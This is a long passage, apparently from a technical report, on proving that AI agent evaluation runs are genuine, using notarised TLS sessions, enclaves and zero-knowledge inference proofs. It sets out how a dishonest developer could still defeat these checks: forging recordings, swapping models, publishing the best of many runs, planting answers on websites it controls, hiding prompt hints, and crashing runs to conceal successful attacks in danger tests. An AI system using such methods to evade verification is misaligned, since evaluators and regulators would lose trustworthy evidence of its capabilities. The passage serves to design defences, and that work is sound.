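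Suppose the model writes `get_charges(2026)`. Inject produces `GET /charges?year=2026` and adds the API key, which the developer later hides from the verifier. The freight company sends back JSON, and Parse extracts the forty numbers. The verifier then does three things:

1. It checks the notary's signature on the exchange and the server's domain.
2. It checks that the request is what Inject produces from the tool call, and that Parse applied to the response gives the observation.
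3. It checks that the output in question matches the one in the attested exchange.

Without the second step, the developer could obtain a genuine reply and then give the model an edited version. The hashes establish which two programs are used but not whether those programs do only what they should, so someone still has to read them. For example, a Parse function that also added up the prices would do part of the agent's work in every run.

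The same method covers the model if the harness calls it through an API. Inject then packs the transcript into a request, and Parse separates the reply into text and tool calls.

### Security of the combined proof

The composite proof contains the evidence for every model call and tool call. Its verifier checks each piece and then checks that the transcript is consistent, meaning that each result appears where the next step uses it. Grigor and colleagues prove a composition theorem for this construction. If each component's proof system is complete, and sound against a set of adversaries Adv_i, the composite is complete and sound against

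Adv_A = Adv_Core ∩ Adv_1 ∩ … ∩ Adv_k,

where k is the number of tools.

If the verifier accepts a false output and the transcript is consistent, at least one piece of evidence must be forged. The probability of this is at most the sum of the forgery probabilities for each piece. For a run of 100 calls, each with a forgery probability of 2^−128, the sum is below 2^−121.

The whole record is secure only against adversaries that every component withstands, and this intersection matters more in practice than the sum. In the import task, a notary's attestation withstands any developer that can't corrupt the notary, and the enclave that relays the price list withstands any developer that can't break into the enclave. The record therefore withstands only developers that can do neither. A developer with physical access to the enclave could add the finished table to the price list, which would make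 the evidence for the other calls useless even though it would still be valid.

Using several kinds of evidence for different components therefore adds ways to cheat. If a developer had a 2% chance of defeating each of four independent kinds, it would have about an 8% chance of defeating at least one. Requiring two kinds of evidence for the same component makes cheating harder, because the developer has to defeat both.

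Grigor and colleagues list as a limitation that the theorem doesn't prevent a host from replaying old proofs, so an evaluation would also need the chain and its run identifier.

*Binding Agent ID* has the zkVM proof for each turn verify the proofs of all earlier turns, so a reader has to check only the last one. However, the agent records its own TLS sessions and holds the session keys when it proves what the sessions contained. DECO's strawman protocol has the same flaw, and verifying one proof inside another doesn't fix it.

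### What VET adds to each call

Grigor and colleagues tested VET with TLSNotary's MPC-TLS and compared it with direct API calls and a TEE proxy, an enclave that relays the request and signs a statement about the exchange. Each new message was 500 bytes and each reply was one kilobyte. The table gives seconds per call, with the ratio to a direct call in brackets.

| Model | Direct | TEE proxy | Notary, 1st round | Notary, 32nd round |
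|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 (1.05) | 3.30 (1.51) | 7.30 (3.35) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 (1.09) | 2.46 (1.37) | 6.61 (3.67) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 4.68 (1.02) | 5.34 (1.16) | 8.86 (1.93) |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 (1.00) | 1.33 (1.77) | 5.94 (7.89) |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 | 1.06 (1.18) | 1.59 (1.77) | 6.03 (6.70) |

By the 32nd round, the notary added between 4.3 and 5.2 seconds for every model, although the ratios vary a lot. Mistral 3B has the worst ratio only because it generates responses so quickly.

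The paper describes the overhead as typically below three times a direct call, but four of the five models exceeded that ratio by the 32nd round. The average over a session is closer to the claim. For example, 32 rounds with Claude Haiku 4.5 took 136 seconds, about 2.4 times as long as 32 short direct calls. The true ratios are probably a little lower, because direct calls also take longer as the history grows.

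Calls slow down because the harness resends the whole conversation each time. With these message sizes, the 32nd request contains about 47 kilobytes, and the 32 requests together contain about 760 kilobytes. The messages and replies come to only 48 kilobytes. The total sent grows with the square of the number of turns.

This suits MPC-TLS poorly, because sending data uses far more bandwidth than receiving it. At the rate TLSNotary projected for its 2025 upgrade, the 32nd request would require uploading about 470 megabytes to the notary. That would take under a second on the 5-gigabit connections in these tests, but 38 seconds at 100 megabits. The messages were also much shorter than most web pages. If the supplier's price list were 50 kilobytes long, it would take up most of the 64 kilobytes that the self-hosted notaries allowed per session, and the harness would have to send it again with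 every later call. Grigor and colleagues suggest summarising older turns to keep requests short, but if a model writes the summary, that call needs evidence too.

The harness also had to use its connections differently. A single long session had to be made large enough in advance for everything it would carry. Setting one up for six rounds took about 9.8 seconds, and it could not be extended beyond those six. The improved harness opens a new session for each call and prepares larger ones in the background while the model is answering. This cut the set-up to about 1.5 seconds and allowed 32 rounds, although each message took slightly longer at first (2.5 seconds instead of 2.1).

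Running the notary inside an enclave made a 32-round session take 1.12 times as long. In their case study, a trading agent called VeriTrade, Grigor and colleagues used a notary for the calls to Claude Haiku 4.5. They used the TEE proxy, which reads everything it relays, only for public market data. A trading decision took 5.80 seconds on average with this setup, compared with 4.20 seconds when the model calls also went through a TEE proxy.

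A TEE proxy can be very small. In *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) built AEGIS for the routers that many agents use to reach several model providers. A malicious router can rewrite a model's tool calls before the agent receives them. AEGIS handles the plaintext with 851 lines of trusted code and adds about six milliseconds per request. It protects the client, so an evaluation would also need it to sign each exchange for outsiders to check.

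### Can the history vouch for itself?

Every model call needs its own evidence. The last request contains the whole conversation, but attesting it alone doesn't show that the model wrote the earlier turns. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that developers can write earlier assistant turns themselves. A developer could write a turn in which "the model" has already worked out all forty totals, then attest the genuine reply that follows.

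Some APIs can keep the history on the provider's servers, which removes most of the repeated data. According to OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a request can contain only the new message and the identifier of the previous response. Anthropic offers something similar in beta. The verifier can check that each identifier matches the one in the previous attested reply, but it has to trust the provider about what text the identifier refers to. OpenAI can also return a model's reasoning in encrypted form for the harness to send back. The verifier can confirm that the harness returned it unchanged, but can't read it.

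OpenAI also has a faster mode for agents, which keeps one connection open for the whole run. OpenAI's *WebSocket mode* reports that runs with 20 or more tool calls finish up to about 40% sooner. Using this mode with MPC-TLS, however, would mean returning to the single long session that Grigor and colleagues had to abandon.

### When the developer runs the model's API

VET assumes that every outside component, including the model's API, behaves as specified. This assumption is reasonable for a start-up that builds an agent on another company's model and wants to prove the agent's score. The start-up can't change what the provider's server sends, and the attestations show that the start-up didn't alter the replies afterwards.

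In most evaluations that matter to regulators, the developer of the model also runs the API. An attested reply then shows only that the developer's own server sent it. The notary would sign the reply even if it came from a larger model, from the right model with a hidden prompt, or from an employee who knew the answer. In terms of the theorem, the core's evidence no longer withstands the developer as an adversary, so the composite doesn't either, however good the evidence for the tools is.

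*AEX* (Guan, 2026) describes an extension that lets an API provider sign each request together with its response. The paper states that the signature doesn't prove which weights produced the response or that there was no hidden prompt, and that a malicious provider's signature proves only that the provider signed.

Outsiders can't easily tell from the replies alone whether a provider has substituted another model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines providers that swap in a compressed model, mix two models at random, or evade benchmark tests, and finds such substitutions hard to detect from outside. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited 17 unofficial services that claim to resell well-known models. By Guan's account, nearly 46% of the endpoints tested failed a check of the model's identity. The auditors could compare the resellers' models with the official APIs, but a developer's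 own secret model has no official version to compare against.

The identity document can require different evidence for the core, such as a proof that the committed weights produced each reply. The record would then be secure against a dishonest developer too, as long as the evidence for every tool is.

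## Can a whole agent run be proved in zero knowledge, and at what cost?

When a developer runs its own model's API, a notary's signature on the model's replies proves very little. A zero-knowledge proof can replace the signature by showing that each tool call came from the committed weights. If the same proof also checks the tools' evidence and the scoring, readers can verify the score while the weights, freight charges and API key stay secret.

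### What the proof must enforce

The example here is turn 2 of the import task, the request to the freight company. K is the secret API key, q_2 is the request, R_2 is the raw reply, and S_3 is the Merkle root of the sandbox's files after the last call. VET's function Inject turns a tool call into a request, and its function Parse turns a reply into an observation. Tok splits text into tokens, and ‖ joins pieces of context. The developer has to show that it knows hidden values that satisfy every line of this table.

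| Constraint | What a developer could do without it |
|---|---|
| H(W, r) = c_W | Use a different model |
| a_2 = M_W(h_2) | Write the tool call by hand |
| q_2 = Inject(a_2, K) | Request something else, such as the 2019 charges |
| A recognised notary signed the freight company's domain, commitments to q_2 and R_2, and the chain's link ℓ_1 | Invent the reply, or reuse one from another run |
| o_2 = Parse(R_2) | Edit the reply on its way to the model |
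| h_3 = h_2 ‖ a_2 ‖ Tok(o_2) | Slip a hint into the context, or leave text out |
| costs.csv is a file in S_3, and s = 1 only if it matches the committed answer | Grade a file that the agent didn't produce |

The last line applies once, at the end of the run. Turn 1 has the same constraints as turn 2. In turn 3, a proof that the script ran replaces the notary's signature, and this proof must show that the script's input files contain o_1 and o_2.

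The same word can often be split into tokens in several ways, and the model may respond differently to each. If the proof only checked that the tokens spell out the freight company's reply, a developer could search the possible splits for one that helps the agent's result. The proof therefore has to run the tokeniser on the text. It also has to treat any text in a web page that looks like a control marker as ordinary text, because otherwise the page could pass for the developer's instructions.

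Most of these constraints involve hashing, parsing and signature checks, which a zkVM handles easily. The constraint a_2 = M_W(h_2) takes the most computation to prove, because a large model performs billions of multiplications for every token.

### One pass over the whole transcript

To write each token, a language model processes all the text so far, scores every token in its vocabulary, picks one and adds it to the text. A prover that copied this procedure would prove a separate computation for each token, covering one position for the first, two for the second, and so on. For 512 tokens, that is 131,328 positions in total.

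zkAgent, the system that Wang and colleagues built for proving agent runs, covers each of the 512 positions once. It relies on the causal attention mask. In each attention layer, the model computes a query vector q_i, a key vector k_i and a value vector v_i for every position i. The result at position i is a weighted average of the values up to that point,

Σ_(j≤i) α_ij v_j, where α_ij = exp(q_i·k_j/√d) / Σ_(m≤i) exp(q_i·k_m/√d),

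and d is the length of the key vectors. The mask is the restriction to positions j ≤ i. Later text never enters the formula, so it can't change the result at position i. One pass over the finished transcript therefore gives the same predictions as the model made step by step during the run.

For each token the model generated, the proof has to check that the scores at the previous position lead to that token. If a token came from a tool, the model's prediction doesn't matter, and the tool's evidence has to account for the token instead.

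zkAgent also proves the steps at either end of the model: looking up the vector for each token, encoding its position, and decoding the final scores into a choice. Without the decoding step, a developer could prove the correct scores and then pick whichever token it liked.

### Rounding without looking ahead

These proof systems work with whole numbers but models work with fractions, so provers quantise the model. They choose a scale s and replace each number x with the whole number nearest to x/s.

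Many quantisation schemes choose the scale s to fit the data, for example so that the largest number in a layer fits the available range. In a one-pass proof, this can let later text affect earlier predictions. Suppose an odd string in the freight company's reply produces the largest number in some layer. The scale then changes for the whole transcript, which changes the rounding at the positions where the model wrote its first tool call. If two tokens were nearly tied there, the wrong one might score higher in the proof, even though the model wrote the call before the reply arrived.

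Fixing the scale beforehand from sample texts avoids this, but an unusual web page could then produce a number outside the range, leaving an honest developer unable to prove its run.

Wang and colleagues set the scale from the weights, not the input, and call the result "unconditionally complete", meaning that an honest prover can always produce a valid proof. This works because models normalise their vectors between layers, which limits the length of a vector x, and the dot product of x with a weight vector w can't exceed ‖w‖·‖x‖. The scheme probably loses some precision, since the range must include extreme values that almost never occur.

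### What zkAgent achieved

Wang and colleagues tested zkAgent on a 512-token transcript with GPT-2, a 2019 model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. Proving took 0.40 seconds per token, or about 205 seconds in total, and checking took 0.42 seconds. They report that proving was 767 times as fast as with the system in *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), where checking took 4,361 seconds.

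Most of the gain in proving speed probably comes from making one proof for the whole transcript instead of 512 separate proofs. The ratio implies that zkGPT took about 307 seconds per token. If each token had its own proof, one zkGPT proof took only 1.5 times as long as zkAgent's single proof.

Wang and colleagues also proved a real coding-assistant run in 99.74 seconds, and checking the proof took 0.28 seconds. They don't name the model or the tools in their abstract. At the GPT-2 rate, 99.74 seconds would cover about 250 tokens, less than a page of text, while a modern coding agent can easily use tens of thousands.

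zkAgent attaches a subproof to each tool observation and combines everything into one final proof. A zkVM subproof can cover a program such as the import script, and a zkTLS subproof can cover a reply from a remote server. But a developer who alone held all the session keys could have forged the TLS recording before proving anything about it, so an evaluation that used zkAgent would still need a notary or auditor in every live session. The final proof can show that the notary's signature is valid, so readers don't have to check it themselves, but they still have to trust the notary.

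### A recursive proof without a witness

BAID, the system in *Binding Agent ID*, has no such witness. It proves an agent's work turn by turn in the RISC Zero zkVM. Each turn's program verifies the previous turn's proof, checks a recorded TLS session, reads the model's chosen action, carries it out and updates the agent's state. Before the first turn, two other proofs show that the operator's face matches the registered owner's and that the agent's configuration matches a hash on a blockchain.

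The model runs on a remote service, and BAID treats the model's replies like any other web data. The proof therefore covers what the harness did but not the model's computation.

BAID's TLS check takes the recording and the session keys as private inputs. It verifies the server's certificate, derives the keys, decrypts the reply, checks the reply's tag and hashes the text. A recording forged as in DECO's strawman protocol, with the freight company's real certificate and an invented list of charges, would pass all these checks.

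According to the BAID paper's security analysis, an attacker can't forge a recording without breaking TLS. But the paper's threat model lets the attacker control the machine that runs the agent, and that machine holds the TLS keys. Like zkAgent, BAID would therefore need a notary in each session.

The timings are still a useful guide to how long proving a harness takes. On an Apple M1 computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, each of three turns took 38 to 40 seconds to prove, although the program ran in under 20 milliseconds. The last proof took 93 milliseconds to check. The paper's appendix gives a constant proof size of 150 to 250 kilobytes, but the measured proofs grew by about 250 kilobytes a turn, from 737 kilobytes after the first turn to 1,236 after the third. At those rates, a 50-turn run would take about half an hour to prove, and the final proof would be around 13 megabytes.

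### Proofs for models of useful size

Inference proofs have recently reached much larger models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype, on 2 November. Anthropic built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

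The provider first encodes its weights and publishes a commitment to them, which takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. It then answers requests as usual. Separate hardware later repeats each computation, records the intermediate values and proves that they follow from the committed weights. Chatbot users might receive a tampered answer before the proof arrives, but the delay does little harm in an evaluation.

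The test model was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. In many of its layers, a small router sends each token to one of 128 specialised blocks, called experts, and a further expert processes every token. 孙 (2026), in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, explains that FlashProve proves only the computations of the experts that ran, checks that the router chose them correctly, and hides which ones they were.

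On one Nvidia H100 graphics card, a proof for a single 1,024-token request took about 58 seconds. A batch of 24 requests took 223 seconds, a rate of 110 tokens a second. Each proof was about 19 megabytes and took 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor.

The figure of 110 counts every token in the request, but the main test checked only one output token per request. 孙 reports that checking every token of a reply made no measurable difference to the proving time, as the causal mask would suggest. Counting only the reply tokens, the rate was 39.1 a second. For agents, 110 is the relevant figure because the proof has to cover the observations too.

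FlashProve needed about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a popular program for running models, took to process the same prompts. The ratio was 94 at the heaviest load tested. An ordinary agent run also generates text, which takes longer per token than reading it, so the ratio for a complete run should be lower.

Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only proof published for Maverick before FlashProve took 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens. VerInf, the system that produced it, ran on a DGX Spark, a much smaller machine than FlashProve's, so the gap between the two systems reflects hardware as well as better methods. VerInf's proof was 93.6 gigabytes and took 17.7 hours to check.

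Attestable, a start-up founded in 2025 (CTech, *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI*), published results for a smaller model and longer texts. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* quotes the figures from Attestable's own blog in August 2026. On one H100, Attestable proved inference by Google's Gemma 4 31B at 53 tokens a second for one text of 16,000 tokens, and at 77 a second for a batch of four texts of 4,000. The proofs were at most 8 mebibytes and took under 0.7 seconds to check. Attestable had not named its proof system, so outsiders could not judge the system's security.

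*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves all the tokens generated for a prompt. Spreading the work over several machines raised its speed to 1,855 tokens a minute, or about 31 a second. The table gives its speeds on a single machine.

| System | Model | Tokens proved per second | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | 2.5 | 0.42 s |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 2.9 | 1 to 3.7 s |
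| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 1.4 | 1 to 3.7 s |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | 53 | 0.16 to 0.65 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 110 | 17 s |

The rows differ in hardware and text length, so they can't be used to rank the methods, but they show that these proofs are now fast enough for more than toy models.

*NANOZK* (Wang, 2026) splits a model into layers and proves each one separately, so that many machines can share the work. The abstract reports 43 seconds for "GPT-2 scale transformers", but according to noze, that is roughly the time for one component of a layer, including set-up. The complete layers that Wang measured were at most a sixth of GPT-2's width, and the 68 seconds reported for a full-width layer is a projection. GPT-2's smallest version has twelve layers, so proving them one after another at that rate would take nearly 14 minutes.

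*OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) builds proofs from reusable operations that developers can combine for different model designs. This could help with secret models, whose designs may not be supported by any published prover.

Large provers are also complicated and can contain errors. FlashProve's designers wrote machine-checked proofs of its main security properties, but Pogorelec reports that the designers don't promise that the paper, the formal protocol and the running code all match. Given what happened to Google's proof about quantum circuits, an evaluator should have outsiders try to break the code before relying on it.

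### A rough estimate for 100,000 tokens

A frontier model might use 100,000 tokens on one long task. Neither FlashProve nor the version of Attestable's prover described in August accepts a text that long, so any cost estimate is an extrapolation. The estimates below assume that the model uses 100 billion parameters per token, that proving time grows in proportion to that number, and that an H100 costs $3 an hour. The parameter count is a guess, because frontier developers rarely publish their models' sizes.

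Attention compares each token with all earlier ones, so its work grows with the square of the text's length. Most of the other work grows in proportion to length. In a batch of 24, FlashProve takes 9.3 seconds per 1,024-token request. A 100,000-token request would take 98 times as long if all the work grew in proportion to length, and about 9,500 times as long if all of it grew with the square.

Attestable's two speeds narrow the range. At 77 tokens a second, each token in a 4,000-token text takes 13.0 milliseconds. At 53 a second, each token in a 16,000-token text takes 18.9. A straight line through these points gives

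time per token = 11 ms + 0.49 ms × (length in thousands of tokens),

or about 60 milliseconds per token at a length of 100,000. The complete run would take Gemma 4 31B about 100 minutes, and a model with 100 billion active parameters 3.2 times as long.

| Basis of the estimate | Time on one H100 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| FlashProve, all work proportional to length | 1.5 hours | $4 |
| Attestable, straight line through two speeds | 5 hours | $16 |
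| FlashProve, all work growing with the square of length | 6 days | $430 |

The middle row is the best guess, though it rests on two measurements from one company. If Gemma 4 resembles Gemma 3, most of its layers attend only to nearby text, and the time would rise faster for models without this restriction. Memory is another obstacle because the prover has to store or recompute intermediate values for the whole text.

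At $16 a run, proving a benchmark of 500 such tasks would cost about $8,000 and occupy 100 cards for a little over a day. A large AI company could easily afford that for an important test, but probably wouldn't do it for every version of a model during training.

### Random choices and rounded weights

FlashProve's main test checked that the model's output was its highest-scoring token, but agents usually pick tokens partly at random. A proof can handle this if the random numbers come from a fixed seed. Suppose token v has the score z_v. The prover hashes the seed, the position and v to get a number u_v between 0 and 1, computes g_v = −ln(−ln u_v), and picks the token with the largest value of

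z_v/τ + g_v,

where τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choices are. This gives every token exactly the probability it has in ordinary sampling. The proof still only has to find the largest number in a list, plus the extra work of adding the noise. As with random numbers in the sandbox, the seed should come from the auditor after the developer has committed to the weights.

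Rounding is harder to deal with. Companies normally run their models in floating point, often at mixed precision. FlashProve used a third party's 4-bit version of Maverick, converted to integers. Attestable keeps floating point for the non-linear steps but rounds the numbers in matrix multiplications to integers. Each proof is therefore about a slightly different model from the one customers use.

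An ordinary run may also be impossible to prove afterwards, because the rounded model used in the proof may produce different tokens. If rounding changed one token in a thousand, a run in which the model wrote 5,000 tokens would have less than a 1% chance of matching throughout. The developer should therefore run the evaluation on the rounded model. The score then applies only to that model, which can perform worse than the original, as Schnabl and colleagues' compressed model did on MMLU. A developer might welcome a lower score in a test for dangerous capabilities, so the auditor should first compare the two versions on ordinary tasks.

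### When the context doesn't fit

FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens rules out almost any agent. If the supplier's price list is 50 kilobytes, it alone contains about 12,500 tokens. The whole import task, at perhaps 14,000 tokens, would just fit within Attestable's 16,000-token limit, and the proof would take about four and a half minutes at the speed Attestable reported.

A developer could divide a longer run into segments. Models store the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache to avoid recomputing them. The proof of one segment could end with a commitment to this cache, and the next proof could start from it. The developer would not have to process the whole text at once, but would still have to compare the tokens in each new segment with everything in the cache.

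One-pass proving also requires that the context only grow. Many harnesses shorten it by summarising old turns or deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and the prover has to start a new pass after each change. In the worst case, every turn needs its own pass. If each of 50 turns added 2,000 tokens and the harness also changed something near the beginning each time, the passes would cover up to 2.55 million tokens instead of 100,000. Evaluators can avoid these extra passes by choosing a harness that doesn't alter earlier context.

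### Proving only a random sample

Proving a few randomly chosen parts of the evaluation takes less computation than proving all of it. The developer first commits to every complete trace with a hash chain. The auditor draws the sample only after that, and the developer has to prove every part in it. A missing proof has to count as a failure, or a dishonest developer could avoid proving a part by blaming a broken machine.

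Suppose a run has T turns, k of them false, and the auditor checks m at random. The chance of finding at least one false turn is

1 − C(T−k, m)/C(T, m),

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. With one false turn this is simply m/T, so checking 10 turns out of 50 gives a 20% chance. One false turn can be enough to change an agent's score, as when the developer replaces costs.csv.

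Sampling turns also saves less computation than the sample size suggests. To prove what the model wrote in turn 40, the prover has to process the text of the previous 39. If the auditor picks three turns out of 50 at random, the last one falls at turn 38 on average, so the prover has to process about three-quarters of the transcript. Checking all the model's other tokens in that part would add almost no computation.

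Sampling whole runs works better than sampling turns, and the same formula applies with runs in place of turns. The table shows the chance of catching a developer that falsified some runs of a 500-task benchmark, where each run is worth 0.2 percentage points of the score.

| Runs proved | 1 false run (0.2 points) | 5 false runs (1 point) | 50 false runs (10 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6% | 27% | 96% |
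| 100 | 20% | 67% | over 99.9% |
| 250 | 50% | 97% | over 99.9% |

Proving 30 runs takes 6% as much work as proving all of them and would very probably expose a developer that had added ten points to its score. Checking three turns in every run is almost as likely to expose the developer if each false run contains one false turn, but it takes more than ten times as much work. With committed caches, the developer could prove single turns without including the earlier text, which would make sampling turns worthwhile again.

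Another way to save work is to prove only some of the model's layers. *NANOZK* proposes using a statistical measure to choose the layers that matter most. However, a developer that knew which layers the auditor would skip could alter them. noze quotes the paper as saying that "full soundness still requires verifying every layer".

Sampling reduces only the work that can be done after a run ends. A notary still has to witness every live session, because nobody knows at that point which runs the auditor will select.

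Sampling also suits capability tests better than tests for dangerous capabilities. An extra 0.2 points on a capability benchmark hardly matters, but a single successful attack may be what a regulator needs to know about. If a developer hid one success among 500 runs, a random sample of 30 would have a 94% chance of missing it. For dangerous-capability tests, the auditor should ask for proofs of every run, or at least of every run in which a tool call failed.

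## What can a dishonest developer still do when every response is attested?

If a developer runs the import task with an honest notary in every live session, a proof of every model output, and a chain that links the turns, readers can be sure that the run took place and earned its score. But the developer still decides how often to run the task, when to start, and which results to publish. It might also own one of the websites, and it can disconnect the network at any time.

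### Publishing the best of many runs

The same agent often gets different results on the same task. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) tested five agent configurations on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. Over five attempts, 18% to 46% of tasks moved between pass, partial credit and fail, depending on the configuration.

A developer can exploit this variation by choosing which run to publish. If an agent has a 30% chance of completing the import task, it has a 97% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. In a test for dangerous capabilities, an agent that breaks into the dummy server nine times out of ten has a 65% chance of failing at least once in ten attempts. In both cases the developer can publish a valid proof of the run it prefers. The developer can also choose between runs of a whole test set. On 100 tasks with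 a 60% chance of success each, the best of ten full runs would average about 67.5%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard now called LMArena, let some companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. To measure the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Singh and colleagues recommend that the leaderboard permanently publish every submitted score.

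LMArena sees every entry because it runs the test. But a developer that runs an agent on its own machines can discard runs without anyone else seeing them. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge this problem in *VET Your Agent* and don't guarantee that a host will release every output.

The remedy is to register runs in advance. The auditor fixes the number of attempts per task and issues a number for each run, which goes into the first link of the run's chain. If the developer doesn't return a complete record for a number, the run counts as a failure on a capability test and as a successful attack by the agent on a danger test. The auditor should also publish the run numbers in an open log, because otherwise a developer could hire three auditors and show only the best report. The plan in the IETF draft on agent records was to use an existing IETF design for this sort of transparency. *From Language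 Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) lists "complete denominators" among the things that companies' own reports typically lack.

Registering an experiment in advance doesn't stop a developer from trying out different versions first. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, points out that trying another configuration takes seconds and costs cents. Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an earlier number to influence a later estimate. Depending on the version, a researcher could report strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. In Vaccaro's template, researchers register the exact model, prompts, time limits, retry limits and exclusion rules, and disclose earlier trials. But a dishonest researcher can still register the version that worked and lie about the others.

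Logs can make it harder to fake the order of events. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), the test logs record the code version used, so backdating the decision rules would mean fabricating hours of model output. But a large company could redo the whole run. A better defence is to keep the tasks secret until the developer has committed to the weights and harness. The developer can still practise on similar tasks, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary development.

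### Old replies and convenient moments

The run's chain already stops the developer from using Monday's freight charges on Tuesday, but this requires the auditor to supply a random number at the start. Grigor and colleagues suggest timestamps or a public randomness beacon such as Drand, which regularly publishes unpredictable random values. If the first link contains the value published at noon, the run must have started after noon. A timestamp on the last link shows that the run had ended by that time. The auditor then doesn't have to be online at the start.

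When a source signs its own replies, there is no notary to sign the link. The harness can put the link in the request, and the source then signs the request along with its reply. Gopalakrishna uses a similar method for proofs between agents. Each proof includes the action it authorises and a random number from the request, so an agent can't reuse it for another action or request.

A developer that chooses its own starting time can still cheat. If the beacon also supplies the random seed, the developer can watch each new value, simulate the run privately, and start the official one when the simulation goes well. To prevent this, the developer should have to commit to a beacon value before that value appears. On the live web, it could also wait for the supplier to post a simpler price list, so the auditor should set the schedule. A new session doesn't guarantee new content, because a server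 may send an old cached page.

### Websites the developer owns or can edit

A TLS certificate identifies a domain but doesn't show whose interests its owner serves. A developer could set up a plausible trade website, publish the finished table of import costs there, and wait for the agent's search to find it. The attestation would still be genuine. The test designer can prevent this by fixing a list of allowed sources in advance and checking who owns them.

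Allowed sites may contain pages that the developer can edit, such as wikis, product reviews and discussions in code repositories. The list should therefore specify individual pages or sections as well as domains. If a task needs a page that anyone can edit, the agent should get a version from before the developer learned the task, for example from a frozen snapshot.

Answers posted by strangers can raise scores too. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) examined 2,385 traces from 15 benchmarks for shortcuts such as public solutions. In paired comparisons, the shortcuts inflated scores by 0.45 to 1.00, where 1.00 is the difference between zero and full marks. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) argues that auditors should check separately whether the claimed result occurred and whether information about the answer produced it. With an attested trace, an auditor can at least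 search the observations for the answer. If one web page contains all forty totals, the agent probably didn't calculate them.

A server may also treat the test client differently from everyone else. The freight company knows which customer each API key belongs to, so it could send an easier reply to a developer it has a deal with. To detect this, several witnesses can buy their own keys, send the same request from different places and compare the replies. They should look like ordinary customers, since a company that recognises them can send them the easier reply too. Comparison won't reveal a page that the developer edited for everyone. Differences don't prove fraud either, since honest companies' replies also vary.

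### Hints that never enter the record

The harness could add a sentence to the model's instructions that warns it about a mistake it usually makes. Attested tool responses would not reveal this sentence, because no tool returned it. Only a proof over the model's entire context, like the one Wang and colleagues designed for zkAgent, can rule this out, by requiring every token to come from the committed task, the model's earlier output or an authenticated observation.

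A dishonest developer can still hide hints in the material it commits to. A secret system prompt may contain advice on particular tasks, and a container image may include a file of answers, so someone has to read both. Nobody can read the weights that way, so if the developer trained the model on the tasks before committing to it, the proof will be valid but the score will be inflated.

Sediqin and colleagues use a check that takes less work and can flag some hidden help. For each answer that passed, they look for the correct values in the output of commands the agent ran, in the inputs it read, and in text it wrote directly. If costs.csv contains forty correct totals that no script calculated, the auditor should find out where they came from. All five configurations had passing answers with no traceable computation, though a model can also produce such answers by guessing or remembering.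 The check can miss a made-up value that the agent has passed through a script, because the value then looks calculated.

### Failures the developer causes

A developer testing an agent for dangerous capabilities can cut its connection just before it downloads the details of a software flaw, because nobody can authenticate a dropped connection.

The developer can also cause real errors. If the API allows 1,000 requests a day, the developer can use them up from another computer, and the agent then gets a "too many requests" message with a valid certificate and tags. Cancelling the API key or setting a very short time limit would also work. An attested error message therefore proves that the call failed, but it doesn't rule out that the developer caused the failure.

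Most evaluation software assumes that failures are honest. Sediqin and colleagues leave runs out of their reliability figures if the agent's credit ran out, the sandbox died or the agent made no tool calls. *EnvOS* (2026) checks whether a run was valid before it looks at the result, so that faulty test conditions don't count against the agent. These rules make sense when researchers want to measure the agent and not its equipment, but a dishonest developer can use them to remove bad results:

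| Test | Honest result | What the developer does | Result after exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 60 passes in 100 runs | Crashes 20 runs that are going badly | 60 of 80, or 75% |
| Danger | 10 successful attacks in 100 runs | Crashes 8 runs in which an attack is working | 2 of 92, or about 2% |

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a scorer that marks process and outcome separately. An agent can get 100% for process while failing on outcome if something outside its control blocks the task and it reports this clearly. A developer could therefore get full marks by blocking its own agent and reporting only the process score.

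Scoring an interrupted run as if it were complete isn't safe. According to *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, τ-bench marks an agent that does nothing as correct on 38% of its airline tasks. On those tasks, a developer could disconnect every tool and still get a pass. The auditor should mark an interrupted run as incomplete before it is scored.

The auditor can make deliberate failures harder by holding the API key, setting the time limits, and fixing the number of retries before the test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends recording the settings used at run time and any departure from the plan. When a call fails, the verifier can immediately repeat it over its own connection. If the repeated call succeeds, the developer needs to explain why the original failed.

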